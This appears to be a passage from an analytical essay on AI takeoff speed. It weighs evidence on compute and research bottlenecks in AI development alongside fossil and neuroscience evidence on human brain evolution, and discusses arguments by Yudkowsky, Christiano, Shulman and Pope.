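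The two models lead to different conclusions because compute got cheaper while experiments got more expensive. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth but the best AI model needs 1,000 times as many calculations, a full-size experiment costs 100 times as much. The companies shifted spending from wages to compute. Under the first model, they were buying more of something that had become cheaper, which suggests that compute can replace researchers. Under the second, they spent more on experiments despite the higher price, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

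Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with other selections of the data and another way of calculating prices.

| Data | All compute alike | Full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar in all cases, but an elasticity of 0.89 is below 1, so by their own criterion it would rule out an explosion unless ideas got easier to find. The practical difference is smaller than that suggests. If γ is one half, an elasticity of 0.89 would let research effort rise to at most about 270 times its original level, and 10,000 times as much thinking would raise it about 30-fold. That could still speed up AI research dramatically before it levelled off. With an elasticity near zero, more thinking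 would hardly raise research effort at all.

The figures for research compute are the weakest part of the data. A news report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This matters most for the second model, because a fixed ratio implies that a company can always run the same number of full-size experiments, so the data contain no real changes in one of the two inputs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

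The staff figures also don't separate researchers from other employees, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. No company in the sample had 10,000 times as many researchers with the same compute, so even a precise estimate from past data might not hold in an explosion.

The first model has better data, but the second is probably closer to how frontier research works, at least for methods whose benefits appear only in large models. So the study leaves the question open. Companies could learn more by giving randomly chosen teams extra compute and measuring how much faster they progress. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials.

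### Getting more from each experiment

Yudkowsky expected thinking to matter more than compute. In his MIRI reply, he guessed that researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast might make progress about 50 times as fast, even though they would have to choose smaller and quicker experiments. He thought that giving today's researchers computers 1,000 times as fast would speed up progress at most fivefold. He offered no data for either number, and even his optimistic guess implies that 95% of the extra speed would be wasted.

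Better judgement can reduce the compute needed for each discovery. Suppose a laboratory can run 20 experiments a month and one in 20 succeeds. If AI researchers choose experiments so well that one in four succeeds, the laboratory makes five discoveries a month instead of one. The most it could gain this way is 20 discoveries a month, when every experiment succeeds. To progress faster than that, the researchers would have to find ideas that achieve more or test them with less compute.

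Small tests are the obvious way to reduce the compute that experiments need. If a trial with a thousandth of the compute reliably predicts the full-size result, the laboratory can run 1,000 trials with the compute for one full-size trial. Whitfill and Wu include this in their second model and find that a fixed saving doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, because it reduces the compute needed only once. To escape the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

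Small trials might answer some questions, but the findings of Gundlach and colleagues are discouraging, because small trials would have missed much of the value of past innovations like the transformer.

A learning method that needs less data could help much more, because even full-size experiments would need less compute. If Byrnes is right that a single graphics card might be enough to train a system with human-level ability, a data centre with 100,000 cards could run 100,000 full-size experiments at once, and compute would hardly be a bottleneck. This is another reason the likelihood of a sudden explosion depends heavily on whether such a method exists. Most of today's evidence comes from methods that need huge amounts of data and compute, so it may be a poor guide to one that doesn't.

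AI systems also have an advantage over human researchers because they can pass on what they have learned by copying their weights. Yudkowsky points out that every newborn human has to start learning from the beginning, because nobody can copy knowledge from one brain to another. If 1,000 robots each spend a day in a different kitchen and engineers train one model on all their recordings, every robot can draw on nearly three years of experience the next morning. This is a serious reply to Hawkins, whose examples involve one learner exploring one house.

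Copies are less useful when a single experiment takes a long time. A thousand robots can test a thousand battery designs at once, but testing how a battery holds up after five years of ordinary use takes five years, unless someone finds a reliable way to age batteries faster. Likewise, if an AI's next design depends on the result of a three-month training run, every copy has to wait three months for that result.

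## How did brain size and structure change in human evolution?

Writers cite the growth of the human brain as evidence both for and against a sudden takeoff. Over about three million years, brains in the human lineage roughly tripled in size, and parts of them changed shape. Researchers agree on the overall increase but disagree about how steady it was.

### Measuring the brains of extinct species

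Hominins are humans and all the extinct species more closely related to us than to chimpanzees. Their brains almost never fossilise, so researchers rely on endocranial volume, the volume of the space inside the skull. The traditional way to measure it is to make a cast of the inside of the skull (an endocast) and see how much water it displaces. Most researchers now scan the skull and calculate the volume by computer. The two methods can give different results for the same skull. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, mention one from Ngawi in Java that measured 870 ml by the first method and 959 ml by the second. They think the condition of the skull usually matters more than the method, because many skulls have missing or distorted parts that researchers have to reconstruct.

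The table gives their figures for the main groups.

| Group | When it lived | Average (ml) | Range (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | Today | 405 | – | – |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million years ago | 446 | 387–550 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | About 2–1.5 million years ago | 609 | 509–687 | 6 |
| Early *Homo* from Dmanisi, Georgia | About 1.8 million years ago | 640 | 546–775 | 5 |
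| *Homo ergaster* (early African *Homo erectus*) | About 1.9–1.5 million years ago | 825 | 750–900 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* in Asia | 1.3–0.1 million years ago | 959 | 780–1,225 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 years ago | 1,227 | 1,165–1,325 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | At least 175,000–40,000 years ago | 1,415 | 1,172–1,740 | 25 |
| Ice-age *Homo sapiens* | Until about 12,000 years ago | 1,499 | 1,285–1,775 | 29 |
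| Living people | Today | 1,330 | 1,250–1,730 | Over 500 |

Several of these averages come from only four to six skulls, and neighbouring groups overlap. The largest *A. afarensis* skull had a larger braincase than the smallest *H. habilis* skull. The range for living people is also too narrow, since many healthy adults have brains of around 1,100 ml.

Brains seem to have grown very little before *A. afarensis*. The oldest skull that may belong to a hominin, from Chad, is about seven million years old and had a capacity of 360–370 ml. A skull of *Australopithecus anamensis*, which appeared about 4.2 million years ago, had a capacity of about 370 ml.

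Larger animals usually have larger brains, partly to run their larger bodies. Researchers often correct for this with the encephalisation quotient (EQ), an animal's brain size divided by the size expected for its weight. The expected size comes from a formula fitted to many species. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025) uses data on 4,679 species to show that brain size rises more slowly with body size in heavier animals, so a formula that assumes a constant relationship can give the wrong expected size.

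An extinct animal's weight is also hard to estimate. In *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi*, Cofran, Hurst and Hawks (2026) examined an individual with a 610 ml brain and an unusually complete skeleton. The hip joint suggests a weight of 42.7 kg. Their formula predicts a brain of about 148 ml at that weight, which gives an EQ of 4.1. Other weight estimates give EQs from 3.7 to 4.5. Most skulls are found without a skeleton, which makes their EQs even more uncertain.

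Encephalization quotient (EQ), which measures brain size relative to body size, may not be a better guide to ability than absolute brain size. Cofran and colleagues cite studies in which a primate species' absolute brain size predicted its performance on problem-solving tests better than its relative brain size did. But small-brained lemurs have done as well as larger-brained primates on many such tests.

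### Did brains grow steadily or in jumps?

Some researchers think brains grew gradually within each species. Others think species mostly stayed the same, and brain size jumped when new species appeared.

The largest test so far supports the view that brain size increased within species. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) collected brain volumes for 285 individuals who lived between about seven million years ago and the end of the last ice age. They separated two comparisons that earlier studies often mixed together, one between early and late members of the same species and the other between a species as a whole and species that lived at other times. To allow for uncertain dates, body weights and family relationships, they repeated the analysis with 1,000 versions of the data and 1,000 possible family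 trees.

Within species, later individuals had larger brains for their body size than earlier ones. Between species, brain size depended strongly on body mass, but later species didn't have significantly larger brains for their body mass. Püschel and colleagues conclude that each new species roughly kept the relative brain size its ancestors had reached, and that growth then continued within it. The number of times a lineage had split into new species didn't help predict brain size, which is evidence against the idea that growth happened mainly at those splits.

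The trend was also steeper in later species. It was shallow in *Australopithecus africanus*, steeper in *H. heidelbergensis* and *H. sapiens*, and steepest in Neanderthals. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, which compares species averages, also finds that models with acceleration fit the hominin record better than models without it.

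The main weakness of the 2024 data is body mass. No estimate existed for 184 of the 285 individuals, so the team drew one at random from the known range for the species, and for well-sampled species also matched it to the period and region. Randomly drawn values can't show whether heavier individuals had larger brains, so the finding that body mass made no difference within species is less secure. However, body mass and brain size are only weakly linked within living primate species, and the main results held up in all of the team's alternative analyses.

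Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*. They compared six possible patterns of brain size change against fossils between 3.2 million and 500,000 years old, and gradual growth fitted by far the best. There were 94 fossils, according to Lab Manager's *Brain Size of Human Ancestors Evolved Gradually Over 3 Million Years*.

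Du and colleagues attribute most of the increase in average hominin brain size to growth within lineages. The share is 88% if they divide the fossils into few species, and 64% if they divide them into many. The rest came mainly from larger-brained *Homo* species appearing and smaller-brained australopiths (*Australopithecus* and its close relatives) disappearing, which can raise the average even if no lineage changes. For example, if one lineage averages 500 ml and another 700 ml, the overall average rises from 600 ml to 700 ml when the first dies out.

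The fossils show gradual growth, but Du and colleagues suggest that selection for larger brains came in episodes, with pauses or random drift in between, and that the fossils are too sparse to show the individual episodes. They calculate that constant selection of typical strength would have enlarged brains by about 20% every 300,000 years. Growth within lineages was slower than that in every period except 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago, and selection half as strong would explain the average rate.

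In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) combined data on 233 specimens from 14 earlier studies and found two pauses in the evolution of brain size that were long enough to detect.

| Period | Brain size |
|---|---|
| 3.2–2.0 million years ago | Little net change |
| 2.0–1.5 million years ago | Growth |
| 1.5–0.7 million years ago | Little net change |
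| 700,000–10,000 years ago | Growth |

The boundaries are uncertain: by his tests, the second pause could have ended as late as 400,000 years ago. Diniz Filho (2019) also describes some stability in relative brain size between 1.5 million and 500,000 years ago. The 2018 study could have missed this pattern because none of its six models allowed more than one switch between growth and stability.

Gingerich also estimates that brain size typically changed by about 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, much the same as biologists observe in living animals. The long-run trend was more than a thousand times slower, at 0.00011 standard deviations per generation. Most of the short-term changes must have cancelled out, so the slow overall growth doesn't show that brains couldn't change quickly.

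Tattersall and colleagues argue that brain size increased in jumps. African skulls from about two million to 900,000 years ago show no consistent growth in brain size before *H. heidelbergensis* appears with a much larger brain. They think most increases coincided with the appearance of new species, and that competition between species probably drove them. They also note that brains grew separately in Africa, Europe and Asia, so the cause can't have been local.

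Part of this disagreement is about where to draw the line between species. In Java, brains averaged 917 ml at Sangiran more than a million years ago, 986 ml at the later site of Sambungmacan, and 1,148 ml at Ngandong about 110,000 years ago. If all these skulls belong to *H. erectus*, the species' brain grew by about a quarter over roughly a million years. If the Ngandong people were a separate species, as Tattersall and colleagues think possible, the same skulls show a jump in brain size between species.

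The evidence that brains grew within species seems stronger because it held up under different classifications in both large studies. But the dates of many fossils are uncertain by around 100,000 years, or about 4,000 generations, so an increase that took 1,000 generations would look instantaneous in the record, even if no child had a much larger brain than its parents.

### Did the brain's structure change as well?

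Some traces of brain structure survive because the brain's folds and grooves leave faint marks on the inside of the skull. People use Broca's area, in the lower part of the frontal lobe, for speech and for making stone tools. Its grooves are arranged differently in humans than in other apes.

Many researchers thought the human arrangement of the frontal lobes appeared with the first members of *Homo*. *The primitive brain of early Homo* (Ponce de León, Bienvenu and colleagues, 2021) compared endocasts from Africa, Georgia and Southeast Asia and concluded that it appeared later. The Dmanisi people in Georgia had left Africa by about 1.8 million years ago, but their frontal lobes were still organised like those of great apes. African skulls younger than 1.5 million years and all the Southeast Asian ones had a more human arrangement. Philipp Gunz, an anthropologist who took no part in the research,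 told Science News that this was about a million years later than people had thought (*Ancient humans may have had apelike brains even after leaving Africa*).

A skull from Kenya supports the later date. *Broca's area, variation and taxic diversity in early Homo from Koobi Fora* describes an endocast about 1.9 million years old that still has the older arrangement. However, other parts of the frontal lobe may have changed earlier. Falk (2014), in *Interpreting sulci on hominin endocasts*, identifies a groove higher on the frontal lobe of *Australopithecus* that resembles the human pattern more than the ape one. The brain probably reorganised region by region rather than all at once.

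An endocast shows only the brain's surface, and even that can mislead. Cofran and colleagues warn that a wide frontal region could reflect how the brain sits above the eye sockets rather than extra brain tissue. Nobody can tell from a skull how many neurons the brain had or how they were connected.

Researchers have to compare living species to study how the number of neurons changed. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a method in which researchers turn brain tissue into a uniform liquid and count the cell nuclei in small samples. People have about 86 billion neurons by such counts. *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas.

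The human brain therefore has about 3.1 times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's and, on the averages in the first table, is about 3.3 times as large. This is why Herculano-Houzel describes it as a scaled-up primate brain. Its total number of neurons stands out, but *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that it has the mass expected of a primate with that many neurons, and the expected ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons elsewhere.

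Primate brains also fit more neurons into the same space because they grow mainly by adding neurons. In other groups studied, neurons tend to get larger as brains do, so doubling brain size less than doubles the number of neurons.

Brain size and total neuron count can both mislead when the species are very different. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The elephant's cortex had only about 5.6 billion, compared with around 16 billion in a human cortex. The figure for the human cortex is uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and each found that some people had at least twice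 as many as others.

A scaled-up brain can still have new connections or develop differently. Human newborns' brains, for example, are about as large as those of adult chimpanzees, but Cofran and colleagues note that they already differ in shape from those of any other ape at any age.

Genetic research may eventually explain how the cortex grew. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage* proposes that a small section of protein called DUF1220 was a major cause, because species with larger brains and more neurons have more copies of the DNA that encodes it. This is a correlation, and those species differ in many other ways. The evidence is more direct for *ARHGAP11B*, a gene that people have and chimpanzees lack. When researchers added it to mouse embryos, the embryos produced more of the cells that make cortical neurons. But this doesn't show how much of the human increase came from that gene,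 and DNA that controls when and where other genes are active probably mattered too.

### What did a larger brain cost?

A large brain needs a lot of food. According to *Econeurobiology and brain development in children*, the human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its daily energy, so a kilogram of brain uses about 12 times as much energy as a kilogram of the rest of the body. A brain's energy needs rise roughly in proportion to its number of neurons. A gorilla already spends about eight hours a day eating, so it would have great difficulty eating enough to support a brain with three times as many neurons.

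Herculano-Houzel thinks human ancestors escaped this limit by cooking, which makes food easier to digest and lets people get more calories from it. Meat and stone tools could also have helped by giving them richer food. Diet and brain size may have reinforced each other, since a better-fed hominin could support a larger brain and use it to find more food. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* describes brain evolution as a set of such cycles, some within one lifetime and others across generations.

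Mothers bore much of the burden of larger brains. Cofran and colleagues cite a theory that an ape mother can't feed her young without help if the species' average brain size is above about 700 ml. The average *H. habilis* brain was below this limit and the average *H. ergaster* brain was above it. If the theory is right, other members of the group must have started helping to feed children around the time *H. ergaster* evolved.

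Birth also limited brain size, because a baby's head has to fit through the pelvis of a mother who walks upright. Some researchers think the mother runs short of energy for the growing baby before the pelvis becomes the main obstacle. Either way, roughly two thirds of human brain growth happens after birth, while the child still depends on other people for food. A long childhood gives children more time to learn, but they take longer to become independent and have children of their own.

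Despite these drawbacks, larger brains may have evolved without natural selection favouring them directly. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) describes a mathematical model that starts from australopith-sized brains and bodies and reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. In the model, selection acts on egg-producing follicles in the ovaries, and brain size increases because it is genetically linked to the follicles' development. This happens only under certain conditions, including a difficult environment and knowledge that seems to build up over generations. The model shows that this process could have produced the increase, but it doesn't establish that it did.

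### Species that don't fit the pattern

Brains didn't grow in every lineage. *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, was about a metre tall and had a brain of roughly 430 ml, hardly larger than a chimpanzee's, even though it lived only about 100,000 to 50,000 years ago. The brain volume comes from a single skull. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* credits the species with sophisticated tools and perhaps the ability to navigate at sea. The claim about navigation is much less certain, because its ancestors could have reached the island by accident, for instance on floating vegetation.

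*Homo naledi* lived in South Africa between about 335,000 and 241,000 years ago, around the time *H. sapiens* emerged. Its three measured brains range from only 465 to 610 ml, but Cofran and colleagues find a heavily folded frontal lobe and a human-like arrangement of Broca's area, which suggests that some structural changes didn't require a large brain. They also report that its finger bones look like those of a habitual toolmaker, although nobody has found a clear set of stone tools in the cave where it was found.

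The strongest claim about *H. naledi* is that it buried its dead. Its bones lie more than 30 metres underground, at the end of over 80 metres of difficult passages. Berger, Makhubela and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for deliberate burial of the dead by Homo naledi*, argue that it dug pits there for the bodies. *Meaning-making behavior in a small-brained hominin, Homo naledi, from the late Pleistocene* makes the same case, citing disturbed layers of sediment and bodies that seem to have been covered before they decomposed.

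The small brain is well established, but other researchers dispute the burials. If real, they would be the earliest known burials by any species. Natural processes in a cave can also move bones and disturb soil. Saying that the species carried bodies into a cave would be a more modest claim than saying it dug graves, and Cofran and colleagues point out that many animals show some special behaviour towards their dead. John Hawks is an author of both their review and the burial paper, so the two aren't independent.

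Neanderthals raise the opposite problem, because their brains were as large as ours, but Tattersall and colleagues think that only *H. sapiens* developed symbolic thought, the ability to represent the world in symbols and rearrange them to imagine how things might be. Other archaeologists credit Neanderthals with ornaments, the use of pigment and perhaps cave paintings, though the dates of the paintings are disputed. If Neanderthals did think differently, total brain size would not explain the difference, but the cerebellum might, since it seems to have been larger in modern humans.

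Human brains may have shrunk recently. Tattersall and colleagues report that average brain volume fell from 1,499 ml in the ice age to 1,330 ml today. They call this a 12.7% drop, but relative to the ice-age figure it is 11.3%. They suggest that symbolic thinking needed less brain tissue than the older way of thinking, so a smaller brain could do more with less energy. Gingerich, however, finds only a slight reduction since the ice age.

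Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues argued in 2021 that human brains shrank about 3,000 years ago as societies became more complex. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no clear reduction. They also objected that the data included few skulls from that period. The comparison with ice-age skulls has a similar weakness, since it relies on only 29 of them. If those skulls came from larger-bodied people or included more men than women, their average would be higher even if brain size had not evolved. A small decrease is possible, but the evidence for a large one is weak.

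### Brains and technology

Changes in technology often came at different times from changes in brain size. The next table sets the two side by side.

| When | New technology | Average brain of the likely makers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2.6 million years ago | First stone tools | About 450 ml |
| 1.78–1.6 million years ago | Handaxes | About 825 ml |
| 600,000–200,000 years ago | Throwing spears, tools with handles, built shelters | About 1,230 ml |
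| Around 100,000 years ago | Clear signs of symbolic behaviour | Similar to today or slightly larger |
| About 12,000 years ago | Farming | Similar to today |
| About 250 years ago | Industry | About 1,330 ml |

Each date marks the oldest good evidence, so the real beginning may have been earlier, especially for things made from wood or skin, which rarely survive.

Stone tools came before the main growth in brain size. Tattersall and colleagues find no increase among australopiths after toolmaking began, although better food from butchered animals may have made later growth possible. Handaxes appeared at about the same time as larger brains, but people then mostly refined the same design for hundreds of thousands of years. *H. heidelbergensis* best fits the expected pattern of larger brains accompanying new technology, because its larger brain appears in the same broad period as several new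 technologies, including spears and shelters.

*H. sapiens* existed by about 230,000 years ago, and a skull from Herto in Ethiopia, about 160,000 years old, already had a braincase of around 1,450 ml. Tattersall and colleagues think symbolic behaviour began much later, around 100,000 years ago, when people whose brains were already capable of language invented language. Other researchers trace modern behaviour further back, to the African Middle Stone Age, which was under way by the time of *H. naledi*. In their view, the change was more gradual, and the first symbolic objects are the easiest part of it to find.

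Farming began well over 200,000 years after the first *H. sapiens*, and industry followed within about 12,000 years. Neither coincided with any known increase in brain size.

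## Does the history of the brain support a sudden explosion?

Writers draw opposite conclusions about AI from the history of the brain, mainly because they disagree about why brains grew and how much the extra size helped.

### What brain growth implies about returns

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper makes the most detailed argument from fossils to an intelligence explosion. He treats the growth in brain size as evidence that extra brain tissue brought rising gains in fitness (success at leaving descendants), presumably because the brain's algorithms had improved. In *New report*, his online summary of the paper, he rejects the reading that a brain three times as large is three times as intelligent.

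He starts from the fact that a body divides its energy among the brain, the immune system, the muscles and so on. If an extra calorie did more good in the immune system than in the brain, individuals who used it there would leave more descendants. Over time, an extra calorie should come to do about the same amount of good in every part of the body.

Suppose a mutation lets the brain do its usual work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking would bring little benefit, the species should keep the energy saving and end up with a smaller brain. Yudkowsky compares this to buying efficient light bulbs for a house that is already bright enough, which lowers the electricity bill. But hominin brains grew, so he infers that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to light so many more rooms that their bills go up.

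This argument works only if large brains didn't also become easier to support. If they did, brains could have grown even if extra intelligence was no more valuable than before. Cooking, meat and help with childcare could have made large brains easier for hominins to support. Yudkowsky could answer that easier access to food would also support bigger muscles, so it doesn't explain why the brain's share of the body's energy rose. That is a fair answer, but cooking also reduces the work of digestion, which frees energy for other organs. And in González-Forero's model, brains grow without any direct selection for brain size.

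Even if the returns did rise, better algorithms would be only one possible reason. A hominin surrounded by skilled toolmakers can learn more useful things with the same brain than one with nobody to copy.

Yudkowsky points out that human ancestors didn't need brains 100 times as large to reach human intelligence, so the claim that each step up in intelligence requires exponentially more computing power can't be true of every route to human intelligence. He admits that the evolutionary record gives very little quantitative information about the returns on larger brains.

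### Were the returns diminishing?

If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder to evolve than the last, later stages of human evolution should have taken much longer than earlier ones. Yudkowsky sees no sign of this. He describes brain size as growing linearly or somewhat faster. This agrees with Püschel and colleagues' finding that the trend was steeper in later species, but fits less well with the long pauses that Gingerich found.

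He also argues that if returns were diminishing, rival species should nearly have caught up with us. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none has displaced the rest by having better poison, but only one living species builds rockets.

Humans had near rivals until recently. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and survived until about 40,000 years ago, and brain size increased separately in Africa, Europe and Asia. This looks rather like the close race Yudkowsky associates with diminishing returns. Our present lead over other animals may be due in large part to the disappearance of our closest competitors.

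His other argument uses the mathematics of natural selection. If a mutation raises fitness by a fraction s, it has a chance of about 2s of spreading to a whole population of N individuals, and takes about

2 ln(N) / s

generations to do so. With a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000, that is a 6% chance and about 875 generations, or 22,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. With a 0.03% advantage, it is a 0.06% chance and about 2.2 million years. If the benefit of each new mutation had shrunk to almost nothing, brains would hardly have evolved at all.

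This sets a lower limit on the benefit of any single mutation that spread through the population. But brain size depends on many genetic variants, and selection can change the average considerably by making thousands of them slightly more common before any one reaches everybody. The limit also applies to the mutation's effect on fitness, which may differ greatly from its effect on intelligence.

### A small change to an ape's brain

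A simpler argument, which *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes, is more common in debates about takeoff. Human ancestors were once no more capable than chimpanzees, and a geologically short time later their descendants had language, art and science. Yet the human brain still looks like an enlarged ape brain, so perhaps a small change in a mind can produce a huge change in what it can do.

This would be alarming if it applied to AI. A company that doubles the compute in its largest training run every six months would triple it in less than ten months. If AI had to pass through the same range of ability as our ancestors, it could go from the equivalent of an ape to the equivalent of a human within a year.

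Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, gave a more careful version of this argument in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He relies on Herculano-Houzel's description of the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, and adds that people have an unusually long childhood. In AI terms, a human is a bigger model with a longer training run. AI models have consistently improved as they have grown and trained for longer, so he thinks scale explains much of the difference between people and other animals.

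Shulman also explains why other animals didn't take the same route. If half of a small animal's young die every three months, only about one in 1,000 survives to 30 months. A childhood of 30 months instead of three would therefore lose more through deaths than the survivors could gain by learning. Human ancestors were large and long-lived, and they had language and technology to learn, so a longer childhood benefited them more. Engineers don't have this problem, because a longer training run carries no similar risk of death, and doubling its length only roughly doubles its cost.

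If Shulman is right, scaling supports premise 1 and suggests that AI can keep improving past the point where animals stopped. It gives less support to premise 5, because a mind that improves with size and training should get better gradually as engineers increase both, unless something else changes.

Yudkowsky, by contrast, thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is in their algorithms rather than the size of their brains. He argues that if enlarging an ape's brain were enough to make a human, evolution would have done it much faster. The fossils only partly support this argument. Du and colleagues calculate that constant selection of typical strength would enlarge the brain by 20% every 300,000 years. At that rate, brain size would triple in about 1.8 million years, but it actually took roughly three million. Food shortages and difficult births could explain the delay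 as easily as missing algorithms could.

Comparisons among living people do suggest that brain size isn't the only thing that matters. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman cited a correlation of 0.25 to 0.3 between brain size and cognitive ability. From this he estimated that doubling the size of someone's brain would raise their ability by about two standard deviations, enough to take an average person above roughly 98% of the population. That is a big gain, but it hardly resembles the difference between humans and other apes. The estimate also extrapolates far beyond the range of real human brain sizes, and the correlation could partly reflect other factors, such as childhood nutrition.

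Another of Yudkowsky's arguments bears directly on premise 5. Suppose engineers needed 80 years to build an AI equivalent to *Homo erectus*. He would be astonished if they then needed another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, because the two brains share nearly all their machinery and evolution took far longer to produce the first than to get from there to the second. The argument is reasonable for an AI built like a brain, but he accepts that it doesn't apply to one that matches *Homo erectus* by other means, as chess programs beat people without thinking as people do. Today's language models may be such a case, since they learned to write essays without first learning *Homo erectus* skills such as making handaxes.

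### What was natural selection selecting for?

Christiano accepts that humans gained technological ability quickly, but doesn't expect AI to repeat the jump. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his argument that making technology and doing science contribute little to a chimpanzee's survival, so natural selection never made chimpanzees good at either. It therefore wouldn't be surprising if a few simple changes made them much better at both.

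Christiano argues that the leap in ability from chimpanzees to humans doesn't imply a similar leap in AI, because evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, while designers try to make AI useful at every stage. An AI only slightly simpler than a human mind should therefore already be useful. In this argument, chimpanzees are like the cars of a company that has spent 50 years reducing fuel consumption and has never worked on speed. When it starts to, it can fit bigger engines and wider tyres, and its cars' top speed will leap. AI is like the cars of a rival that has worked on speed for all 50 years, which won't see such a leap because it made the easy changes long ago.

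One reply is that designers may miss simple changes too. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* takes it as obvious that such changes existed, since humans evolved somehow, and asks whether people will always find the equivalent changes to AI. AI companies mostly train models to predict text, score well on tests and please customers, which may not make them good at discovering things. Byrnes's missing learning method would be an example of a change that nobody has found because early versions of it bring no benefit.

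Another difficulty is that natural selection didn't favour advanced science in humans either. Yudkowsky is amazed that people can invent computer science with brains adapted mostly to understanding and outwitting one another. Christiano's argument explains why chimpanzees are bad at physics, but by itself it doesn't explain why humans are good at it. The most likely explanation is that selection for toolmaking, language and social life happened to produce an ability that works on many other problems. That fits premise 1, but the ability could have appeared either suddenly or gradually.

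I think Christiano's argument greatly weakens the simple comparison with apes. A company can test an AI's research ability every month and change its training if the results are poor. Nothing similar happened in human evolution, where an animal with slightly more talent for science gained nothing from it until there was science to do.

### Did culture cause the jump?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the sudden change was in how much each generation could pass on. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI's abilities.) In most species, he says, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genes carry information to the next generation. Human culture lets children start with some of what their parents knew.

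Pope uses rough numbers to show how much difference this makes. If a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of this learning survives in the culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. The calculation very crudely treats one update in a brain as equal to one generation of natural selection. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact fraction that survives, because culture would still be about 1,000 times as fast if the fraction were only one millionth.

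Pope argues that AI developers have no such hidden reserve. They use most of their compute to train one large model, rather than running billions of learning steps and then deleting nearly everything the model learned. They do train each new model from scratch. But if each model uses ten times as much compute as the last, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse of their training would bring a small gain.

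The anthropologist Joseph Henrich also attributes human success largely to what people learn from one another. Hanson took a similar view in his debate with Yudkowsky. If they are right, comparing one human with one chimpanzee greatly exaggerates the difference in their brains, because the human has inherited the discoveries of thousands of generations.

The size of a population can affect whether it keeps its skills. Shulman described on the Dwarkesh Podcast how Tasmania's small, isolated population lost some of its fishing techniques. When few people know a skill, a few unlucky deaths can end it.

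A simple model shows how such losses could delay technology for a long time and then let it take off. Suppose every 1,000 people invent one technique per generation, and a society forgets 5% of its techniques in the same time. A fixed population of 2,000 will settle at about 40 techniques. Now suppose the population can change, and each technique feeds 40 people. A society with 100 techniques has 4,000 people, who invent four new techniques and forget five, so it slowly declines. If each technique feeds 60 people instead, the society has 6,000 people, who invent six and forget five. Technology and population then both grow by 1% per generation, without any change in people's brains.

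This could explain why people made much the same handaxes for hundreds of thousands of years, which otherwise fits poorly with Pope's argument. If culture changes so much faster than genes, the tools should have changed quickly once people could teach each other to make them. Perhaps early hominins passed on too little, or lived in groups too small, to gain knowledge faster than they lost it.

### Can culture explain it alone?

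Stout and Hecht (2017) note that many animals reliably pass traditions from one generation to the next. Culture that keeps building on itself seems to be rare, or perhaps unique to humans. One of the two main kinds of explanation they describe is that individual humans evolved greater intelligence, which let them accumulate more complex culture. If so, most of the visible change came from culture, but a change in the brain made that culture possible.

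Yudkowsky doubts that chimpanzees would understand linear algebra in a million years, even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. Communication and individual intelligence multiply each other's effects, so there may be no correct way to say how much each contributed.

He also doubts that the gains from communication are over, since AI systems could copy complete skills. Humans might be only 1% past the threshold at which sharing knowledge becomes useful. The opposing view is that the first 1% brings most of the benefit, since a civilisation that retains a little knowledge has a huge advantage over one that retains none. Yudkowsky doubts this because the printing press came long after speech and writing, yet seems to have been followed by even larger gains.

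AI may also waste more of its learning than Pope suggests. Most deployed models don't update their weights while they work. If a million copies each solve a problem today, tomorrow's copies benefit only if somebody saves the solutions and makes them available. An efficient way to combine the copies' experience would somewhat resemble the arrival of culture. But companies already save some of that experience as notes and training data, so I would expect a much smaller jump than the one from genes to culture.

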